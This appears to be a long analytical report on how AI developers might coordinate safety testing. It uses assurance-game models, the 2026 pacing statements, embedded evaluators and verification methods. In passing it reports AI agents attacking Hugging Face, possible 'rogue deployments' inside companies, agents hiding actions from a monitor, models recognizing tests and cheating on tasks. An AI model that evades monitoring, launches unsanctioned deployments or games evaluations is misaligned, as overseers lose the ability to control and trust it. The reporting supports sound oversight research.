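How people receive information matters as well as its content. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, asked people to choose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working together for a higher one that depended on their partner's choice. According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, they ran four experiments with 1,033 people and varied who knew what, sometimes giving the information privately and sometimes broadcasting it to everyone by loudspeaker. People were more willing to risk working together when they had common knowledge.

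People therefore seem to respond to common knowledge without reasoning through an endless chain of beliefs. This supports the case for public announcements over private assurances. But the broadcasts in these experiments gave people reliable information about the payoffs, whereas a developer's announcement of its own plans may be false even when everyone has heard it and knows that the others have too.

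### Larger groups

Most of these experiments involved pairs. If a developer has five rivals, and testing is worthwhile only if all of them test, it must be about 92% sure that each one will test, assuming they act independently. An announcement that raises its confidence in each rival from 60% to 85% would help a lot if it had only one rival, but with five, the chance that all of them test would still be only about 44%.

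In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil reported experiments on a game of this sort. Each member of a group chose a level of effort from 1 to 7, and everyone's earnings depended on the lowest level anyone chose. According to Charness's summary, small groups with fixed members reached the best outcome, but large groups did not.

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, repeated the game with groups of nine. If all nine chose 7, each earned $1.30. Someone who chose 1 was certain of $0.70, while someone who chose 7 got only $0.10 if anybody chose 1. If the others choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 pays more on average only when the chance that all eight choose 7 is above 1/2, so a player must be about 92% sure that each of them will.

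About 80% of the players chose 7 in the first round without announcements. If people choose 7 independently at that rate, the chance that all eight of a player's partners do so is about 17%. In three of the four sessions, one person chose 1 in the first round, and the others quickly lowered their choices. Most players were willing to aim for the best outcome at the start of these sessions, but by the end of all four, most no longer were.

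In eight other sessions, everyone announced a number before each round. In six of these, most players were choosing 7 by the end, and in one of those six, all nine players chose it in every round and earned $10.40 each. But announcements did little in the first round, when again about 80% of players chose 7. Their full benefit appeared only with repetition, and developers may get few chances to learn from broken promises before one has serious consequences.

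Announcements can also make things worse for people who believe them. Players in the least successful session with announcements averaged $3.90 over eight rounds, less than in any session without them. In the two sessions where most players ended up choosing less than 7, many people had announced 7 and then chosen a lower number. Blume and Ortmann counted a session as successful if at least five of the nine players chose 7, so the six successes would look less impressive in an assurance game that requires everyone's cooperation.

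One response is to start with a small group. In an experiment that the economist Roberto Weber published in 2006, groups began as pairs, which coordinate fairly easily, and grew slowly. Some kept choosing high effort as they grew, provided newcomers had seen the group's record before joining. By analogy, two or three developers might establish a record of joint testing and then invite others. This would help only if the first members could test without waiting for the rest, and they might not be able to if a rival outside the group was about to take their customers.

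### Acts that cost more to a cheat

Spending money to back up an announcement doesn't necessarily show that a developer is willing to test if its rival does. Suppose B will test if it becomes convinced that A is willing, and will otherwise cut. If A is willing, being trusted raises its payoff by 2, from 2 to 4. If A is unwilling and has the payoffs of the dilemma version, being trusted raises its payoff by 3, from 2 to 5.

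If A spends 1 on an advertising campaign about its commitment to safety, B learns nothing, because willing and unwilling developers would both pay that much to be trusted. If the campaign costs 2.5, only an unwilling developer would pay for it. No campaign price can show B that A is willing, because an unwilling developer will always pay at least as much as a willing one. B needs to see an act that costs a willing developer less than 2 and an unwilling one more than 3.

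The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a theory of costly reassurance to explain how hostile states can come to trust each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union began to do at the end of the Cold War. In this theory, a state that wants to cooperate makes a gesture involving a sacrifice that it can accept but that a state planning to exploit the other would not. The gesture can be a first step in the cooperation.

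Two developers could apply this idea by splitting their tests into two stages, with 60% of every payoff in the table assigned to the first and 40% to the second. Each developer thinks it 50% likely that the other is willing. If they had to decide about all the tests at once, even willing developers would cut, because 50% is below the threshold belief. With two stages, willing developers can test in the first and continue only if both tested. Unwilling developers cut in both stages.

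| | Willing developer | Unwilling developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of testing in the first stage | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Expected gain from being trusted in the second | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The first row comes from comparing the average payoffs of testing and cutting in the first stage. Testing yields 60% of 4 if the rival is willing and nothing if it isn't, for an average of 1.2. It also earns the developer trust in the second stage, which helps only if the rival is willing. That adds an average of 0.4 for a willing developer (half of 40% of its gain of 2) and 0.6 for an unwilling one (half of 40% of its gain of 3). Testing therefore yields a willing developer 1.6, compared with 1.5 from cutting, while an unwilling developer would get 1.8 from testing and 2.1 from cutting. Since only a willing developer gains by testing, each developer can tell which kind of rival it has.

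With these numbers, the first stage must account for between a half and two-thirds of the payoffs. If it accounts for less, an unwilling developer gains by completing it and then cutting the tests in the second stage. If it accounts for more, a willing developer has too much to lose. Making a gesture safer can also make it less informative. Dividing the tests into ten equal parts limits the damage from misplaced trust, but completing the first part is very weak evidence that a developer will complete the last.

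Testing while the rival waits is a poor signal in this example. Whether A is willing or not, it gets 0 instead of 2 while it tests alone, and an unwilling developer has more to gain afterwards. A unilateral pause would be better evidence if a developer that hoped to win the race would lose more by pausing than one that hoped to slow it down. This is plausible if pausing means giving up a lead, but rivals might also suspect that a developer had paused because its next model wasn't ready.

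Some acts are easier for a developer that really tests than for one that plans to cut testing. A developer that tests can hire testers on long contracts, because it needs them anyway, or publish detailed results, because it already has them. One that plans to cut testing would be paying for testers with nothing to do, or would have to fake the results. Letting outside evaluators watch the tests could distinguish the two even better, since a developer that cuts testing has more to hide. A large donation to safety research is more like the advertising campaign, unless the research would interfere with plans to cut testing.

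### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Employees of AI companies published a petition in July 2026. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that he had signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He added that he would like AI companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the American government gets involved.

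The signatories want the American government to support the development of "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI down, in case automated AI research moves too fast for people to understand or control the results. Dario Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

The petition has the features that David Lewis thought a public event needs to create common knowledge. It is on a public website with its signers' names, and anyone who reads it can see that people at rival companies can read it too. OpenAI's leaders may have known from private conversations that senior researchers at Google and Meta were worried. After July, they also knew that those researchers knew OpenAI's staff were worried, and that nobody could easily deny it.

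But it mainly created knowledge that the signatories see a need for government help. They don't promise to slow down or test more, and someone in a prisoner's dilemma would have as much reason to ask a government for help as someone in an assurance game. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A rival that reads this learns that Gao wants coordination and expects OpenAI to keep going without it.

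The signatories don't fully agree about pacing either. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they do not call for a pause and that some have doubts about the tools they are asking for. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take. Because these comments are public, the disagreement is also close to common knowledge.

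The petition is probably better evidence about staff than about companies, since the personal comments don't necessarily represent the employers' views. Chief scientists' signatures matter more than most because they can influence how much testing a company does. A company that planned to race regardless might also have discouraged its senior staff from signing. This makes their signatures slightly costly in the way Kydd's theory requires, though how costly is unknown.

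### The September endorsements

The heads of the companies spoke more directly on September 12, 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reports the order of events in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk quoted it and wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman wrote at 12:30 p.m. that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed working through.

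The public replies created common knowledge much better than the automatic emails in Rubinstein's game. Each reply showed that its author knew of the essay, and everyone could see the replies, so nobody had to wonder whether a private message had arrived. By the evening, it was close to common knowledge that all four men publicly supported pacing. Musk's reply was probably the most informative, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

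It was much less clear what they had agreed to do. Blume and Ortmann's players announced a number from 1 to 7, so everyone knew what keeping their word would mean. None of the three replies, as Berkowitz quotes them, contains an amount, a date or a condition. "We need to pace the frontier" expresses a view about what should happen, and a person can hold that view while waiting for everyone else to start. Berkowitz notes that it was not yet clear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

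Amodei and Altman were more specific about inspection than about speed. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, without waiting for rivals, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution objected that the arrangement would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they settle and publish the details.

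Amodei also attached a condition to slowing down that the other companies can't satisfy. He wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, or those projects would overtake them. Executives who estimate this lead differently could disagree about when the slowdown should end. If one of them sped up again and cited Chinese progress, the others would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason.

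Aumann's objection has some force here, because a company that didn't intend to slow down could also have gained by endorsing the essay. It might have hoped its rivals would slow down, or that Congress would leave the industry alone. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know it had been a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

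Suppose that before September 12 a rival thought a company was equally likely to be willing or unwilling. To become 2/3 sure that the company was willing, the rival would have to think a willing company was twice as likely to endorse the essay as an unwilling one. The ratio was probably closer to 1, because politicians were threatening to act and the other chief executives endorsed the essay within hours. The endorsements may still have been useful if the executives had not yet decided what to do, since Charness's senders mostly kept their word when they spoke before choosing.

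There was one potentially costly act that weekend. In an interview released on September 12, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying the money from a share sale should hurt a company more if it wants to spend that money on racing, so the delay is some evidence of good faith. But companies postpone share sales for many reasons, and investors can put money into a private company too.

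Altman later wrote that with pacing, AI progress would continue to be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". A rival can see when OpenAI releases a model, but not when it would have released the same model without pacing. OpenAI could therefore break this promise without anyone outside the company noticing, and might get no credit for keeping it.

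## What can be verified about a rival's safety testing and intentions?

Rivals could check much about how OpenAI tests its models, but not whether it is moving more slowly than it otherwise would. Verification means that a rival or third party gathers evidence that a developer is doing what it said, without imposing penalties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of verification, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

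### Five claims about testing

When a developer says it has tested a model fully, it is claiming that it ran the tests, ran them on the model it released, tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, and changed its plans when a test went badly. Its rivals will also want to know whether it is secretly building a stronger model.

It is easiest to check that the tests took place, because they leave logs and computing bills, and staff remember them. The Frontier Model Forum describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which an outsider examines how a developer ran its own assessments and whether they support its conclusions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did this for part of an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a survey Anthropic relied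 on.

A developer might test one version of a model and release another. METR, then part of an organization called ARC, examined GPT-4 before release. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, ARC said that to make a reliable judgment it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, which is extra training that can bring out hidden abilities. Evaluators have since received better access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 and the final launch candidates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final version and could read its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. But the tested model may still have different safeguards from the public one. OpenAI (2026) explains that some cybersecurity tests deliberately lower the safeguards to measure what a model can do.

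It is harder to check how thoroughly a developer tested a model than whether it ran the tests it promised. A developer can run every test and learn little if it gives the model few attempts or no tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations just asked models questions, as if they were chatbots, which could miss what a model can do when it works on a task for hours. The best check is probably to have an outside team test the model too. If that team gets the model to do much more in a few weeks than the developer did, the developer didn't try hard enough. But even a diligent evaluator may not reach a clear answer. When METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating by the model.

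To find out whether bad results changed decisions, an evaluator needs to see release schedules and meeting records and interview the people who attended. It can only do this after a test has gone badly, which may not happen for months. The claim that there is no stronger hidden model is the hardest to verify, because an evaluator can't ask for access to a model it doesn't know about. This claim is also important, since *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that a slowdown is harder to sustain when capabilities inside a company stay hidden for a time.

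### From conduct to intentions

All this evidence is about what a developer has done, but its rivals need to predict what it will do next. They have to infer that from its plans, budget, staff incentives and past conduct. For example, they would want to know whether the schedule for the next model leaves six weeks for testing or two days, whether the company has reserved enough computing power for the tests, whether the testers can stop a release, and whether managers' bonuses depend on the launch date.

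Evidence about a rival's safety testing or intentions is useful only to the extent that a developer planning to cut testing would be less likely to provide it. A written plan is weak evidence because it is easy to write. Computing power that a developer has set aside for tests is stronger evidence, because the developer could have sold it or used it for training. A past decision to delay a profitable model after a bad test is stronger still, although the developer's finances or leaders may have changed since.

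Evidence about a developer's safety testing and intentions goes out of date, so rivals need to renew it, especially just before a release and ideally at times the developer can't predict. If the developer knows that an inspector comes on the first of every month, it only needs to be careful on that day.

### How much does a clean report prove?

Suppose an inspector clears an honest developer, meaning one that tests as promised and will go on doing so, 90% of the time, and clears a cheating one 20% of the time. If A thinks B is equally likely to be honest or cheating, then after a clean report the probability that B is honest is

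(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45/0.55,

or about 82%. That is above the threshold belief of 2/3 in the standing example.

If A was only 20% sure of B at the start, the same report raises A's confidence to 53%, and A still cuts. With these error rates, one clean report keeps A from cutting only if A was at least 31% sure beforehand. A second clean report, from an inspector whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, raises A's confidence from 53% to 84%.

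A second inspection adds much less if it isn't independent of the first. Two inspectors who read the same documents and interview the same hand-picked staff will tend to miss the same things. If a cheat who fooled the first inspector has a 70% chance of fooling the second, a clean second report raises A's confidence only from 53% to 59%.

Clean reports are also weaker evidence when the developer chooses which ones to publish. A cheating developer that commissions three independent inspections has a 49% chance of being cleared by at least one, while an honest developer is almost certain to be. If A knows that B could have commissioned three inspections and published only a clean report, seeing one clean report raises A's confidence that B is honest from 50% to 67%, barely above the threshold.

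Mistakes can also hurt honest developers. One honest developer in ten gets a bad report, which would lower A's confidence in a rival from 90% to 53%. A should probably ask for a second inspection before it cuts its own tests.

Both developers have to know the results, because B's next decision depends on what it expects A to do. Suppose both are willing to test, but each is only 50% sure that the other is, and an inspector privately shows A a clean report on B. B doesn't know about the report, so it still expects A to cut testing, and it cuts too. If A realizes this, it cuts even though it is 82% sure that B is willing. Privately showing B a clean report on A too doesn't help, since neither developer would know that the other had seen one. If the inspector publishes both reports, each developer is 82% sure that the other is willing and knows that the other is equally sure. If willing developers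 test, each then expects about 3.3 from testing and 2.8 from cutting, so both can test.

The rates of 90% and 20% are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. Developers could measure them by planting known violations and seeing how many the evaluators find.

### The 2025 cross-evaluation

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for the first time and published the results. According to a Ukrainian news report, Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, support for dangerous actions, self-preservation and the ability to get around safety checks. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved much like its own models, but it had concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Most of the models flattered users to some degree, but o3 did not.

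OpenAI tested whether Claude models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, and whether users could talk them out of their safeguards. It also looked for invented facts and manipulation. The models handled conflicting instructions well and often declined to answer when they might have been wrong.

A rival has a commercial reason to find faults, so its praise should count for more than praise from an evaluator the developer has hired, and its criticism should count for somewhat less. Because the results were published, each company also knew what the other had found. But the tests revealed little about how thoroughly either company had tested its own models before release, and Anthropic's tests left out GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model.

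Access to a rival's models also depends on the rival's goodwill. Mezha reports that earlier in the same month, Anthropic had blocked OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use.

### METR's look at internal models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to checking for hidden models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR studied companies rather than particular releases so that it could repeat the exercise periodically without waiting for a launch.

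METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for AI agents that operate by themselves inside a company when nobody there knows about it or has allowed it. It examined whether the companies' agents had a motive for starting one, an opportunity to do so and the means. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

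The companies could not veto the public report, but METR lists other ways they could influence it. Any company could have withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not have told the public. Companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only where it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

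METR says it stands by its conclusions despite this. But comparisons between companies are what would help a rival decide whether to test. The right to leave silently also makes participation weaker evidence of good conduct, because a company could join without much fear that a bad result would become public.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei and then Altman promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. The Associated Press article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops under Amodei's proposal. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which contains a vaguer pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

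Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, and that the company compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks.

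OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms at length. The main arrangements at the two companies differ considerably:

| Evaluator | What it examines | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and incidents | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
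| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on biological and chemical weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only one training run at first |
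| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Training runs and the internal workings of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That may discourage the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation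 exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Thezvi adds that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The evaluators may learn a lot about the models, but rivals will learn little about whether bad test results change OpenAI's decisions. METR's work at Anthropic should give rivals more evidence of how that company responds to bad results, since it covers the company's practices as well as its models.

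Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) It also describes an earlier investigation, after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. In their own report, they described these agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Evaluators who are given access may still be unable to read more than a small part of the material.

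Anthropic's first embedded evaluator may also lack independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture to the role and will fund its work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant other business with the companies they assess.

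By early November, METR had published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, according to METR's list of its work. The OpenAI assessments were only beginning. Apollo's team of six is due to spend four months at OpenAI, continuing into 2027, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a second, broader assessment early that year. At the end of 2026, rivals therefore knew more about the evaluators' terms of access than about what embedded evaluators would find.

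### Monitoring the research itself

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify compliance with an international agreement that forbids some AI research. It lists 28 methods of checking or supporting compliance but leaves open which research should be forbidden. Several of the methods could also help a developer find out whether a rival is building something in secret.

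Small experiments are very hard to detect. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the new methods used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. No known technique can reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need large data centers to test them. Inspectors could therefore check the code for training runs at known data centers for unfamiliar methods. This wouldn't stop someone from inventing a method in secret, but it would make the method harder to use at scale.

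For known companies, Scher considers automated methods the most promising. An AI system could screen all of a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it had found a violation. Full-time auditors could also work inside the company, as federal inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A cheaper method is to have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way, although Scher thinks this would be useless against a highly competent cheat.

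For secret projects, Scher has more confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects because of their reports, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Competing developers could pay whistleblowers too, but they have no right to search a rival's offices or intercept its messages, so they would need governments to carry out much of what Scher lists.

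Scher concludes that secret data centers are the hardest problem, and that this problem gets worse as AI systems take over research. At present, a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, who could reveal it. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers, few enough to monitor. If AI systems could do the research, a secret project would need only the chips. Scher also warns that governments could misuse these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be overall.

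### Secrets, dependence and models that recognize tests

Developers have good reasons not to show evaluators everything. Details of how a company trains its models can be relevant to judging the risks but also valuable to competitors, and NDTV reports that this leads to disputes and redactions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* also describes the worry that evaluators might carry secrets from one company to another. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes no sensitive information was accessed.

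A rival needs to know whether a developer tests its models properly, and it can learn this without seeing how the developer trains them. An evaluator can read the secret material and publish only its conclusions, as Anthropic proposes. Automated screening would protect secrets better, since inspectors might never see the code, but someone would still have to verify that the software had screened all the code.

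Publishing only conclusions requires rivals to trust the evaluator, and redactions can make that harder. In the pilot that the Straits Times describes, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its agents. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The researchers couldn't independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using, but the researchers had not verified this, so rivals have to trust OpenAI's statement.

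An evaluator that depends on a company for access may also judge it too leniently. In June 2026, METR still needed approval from OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's terms at Anthropic in October were much better, but Anthropic had still chosen its own evaluator. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's risk report, which suggests that dependence doesn't always keep an evaluator from criticizing a company. Developers could reduce the problem by jointly choosing an evaluator that no single company could dismiss, as in Alaga and Schuett's proposal for a mutual auditor.

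If a model can recognize tests, its results can mislead an honest developer as well as its rivals. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training two models to reason about rules against hidden misconduct. In tests, one model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% and the other's from 8.7% to 0.3%. OpenAI warns that the models' growing ability to recognize tests may have distorted these results. Scher says that evaluation techniques robust to this don't yet exist, so a good score can't establish that a model is safe.

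Evaluators can look for evidence outside the tests. Apollo will check whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers during ordinary internal use, which looks less like a test. Evaluators can also read a model's chain of thought, but this works only as long as the text reflects how the model reached its decision.

A rival can still verify that a developer ran its tests properly even if the model detected that it was being tested, but the tests are then worth less to both developers. If the payoff from joint testing in the running example were 3.5 instead of 4, the threshold belief would rise from 2/3 to 80%, and the 82% confidence that a clean report provides would barely exceed it.

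## What have developers promised, and what does competition law allow?

Evaluators can check whether a developer keeps a promise only if the promise is clear. A conditional commitment should therefore state its trigger (the event that obliges the developer to act) and who judges whether it has happened. Developers have made several conditional commitments since 2018, and most leave the trigger or the judge unclear.

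### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made one of the earliest promises in its 2018 charter. OpenAI said it would stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project was "value-aligned", took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, objects that this "assist clause" has no measurable criteria for what counts as value-aligned or close. OpenAI also named no outside judge, so it would decide for itself whether a rival qualified and then settle the details with that rival.

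Under the assist clause, OpenAI would stop competing with its rival instead of matching the rival's tests. A leading developer that trusted the clause could spend longer on testing because it would have one fewer competitor. But if several developers are only months apart, they may never agree that only one of them is close to building AGI.

Anthropic's first pledge, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, was to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic itself would judge whether the measures had fallen behind. It removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

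A credible unconditional pledge assures rivals who are willing to cooperate of a developer's intentions, but unwilling rivals can exploit it. Dropping the pledge protects Anthropic from this, but leaves willing rivals unsure again whether Anthropic will cooperate.

In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's main promise: if there were systems for checking on rivals, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

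This is close to "I will test if you test", although "we expect" sounds more like a forecast than a promise. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but its statement specifies none of these. Anthropic had in mind a pause by several well-funded developers in more than one country, each able to verify that the others had stopped. If four rivals must all pause, and each is 70% likely to do so independently of the others, there is only a 24% chance that Anthropic would have to keep its word.

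A blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, calls the June statement "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse. That may be too harsh. Anthropic's reason for the condition was that pausing alone would mostly change which company was in front. A willing player in an assurance game would say the same, though an unwilling one could also say it without giving anything up.

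### Amodei's plan for pacing

The most detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), came in September and gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation. The second is that in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

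He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He now argues that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, developers gain more from holding back together than they would have in 2023, which lowers the threshold belief.

The plan has three steps. First, each developer admits embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Only the first step committed Anthropic to anything by itself.

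*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains how the second step could work. Developers might agree on checkpoints, such as a certain success rate at exploiting software flaws without human help. If a model reached that rate, its developer would have to show that the model met set alignment standards before developing or releasing it further. Developers might also limit the computing power or structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. A checkpoint would be a much clearer trigger than those in the earlier promises, but somebody still has to choose the success rate and the standards.

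The third step has four levels of international agreement, which the Los Angeles Times lists from the most to the least feasible:

- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons
- testing of models before release, possibly through a global standards body
- a "speed limit" on AI systems that can build improved versions of themselves
- a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development, or even a pause

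Amodei compares the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, replies that satellites can count missiles, but nobody can tell from outside whether a data center is training its own successor or answering questions about recipes. The 1963 test ban treaty similarly left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Embedded evaluators could watch from inside, so the objection is strongest for countries that won't admit them.

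The same article draws on a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one kind of race, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the New Indian Express, Amodei's plan assumes this kind of race, because he wants the United States to slow down while restricting China's access to chips. But in the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and taking away its chips doesn't have that effect. On this view, sharing evidence of danger with China could do more for cooperation than Amodei's essay suggests.

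Amodei doesn't expect voluntary agreements to be enough. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him calling regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". But laws take time, and according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime. So he treats the second step partly as a stopgap until a law can deal with developers that would rather race.

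### Matching can lower standards

A developer that promises to match its rivals may end up doing less testing than it would have chosen alone. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. OpenAI reserved the right, in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger.

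There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. Once one dangerous model is public, a second may add little harm, so the second developer's caution protects fewer people. The clauses can also deter a rival from lowering its safeguards if it would suffer when everyone else did the same, as the threat in "I will test only if you test" can deter a rival from skipping tests.

A promise to match a careless rival is much easier to trigger than a promise to match careful ones. One careless developer is enough to trigger the first, and everyone can see when that developer releases its model. Anthropic's June condition for matching careful rivals required every relevant rival to pause and someone to verify that they had. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of lowering its standards this year for reasons of its own. If they have all promised to match the least careful, there is a 41%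 chance that all five end up with lower standards. If each instead waits until three have lowered theirs independently, the chance is under 1%, although the developers must then put up with one or two careless rivals.

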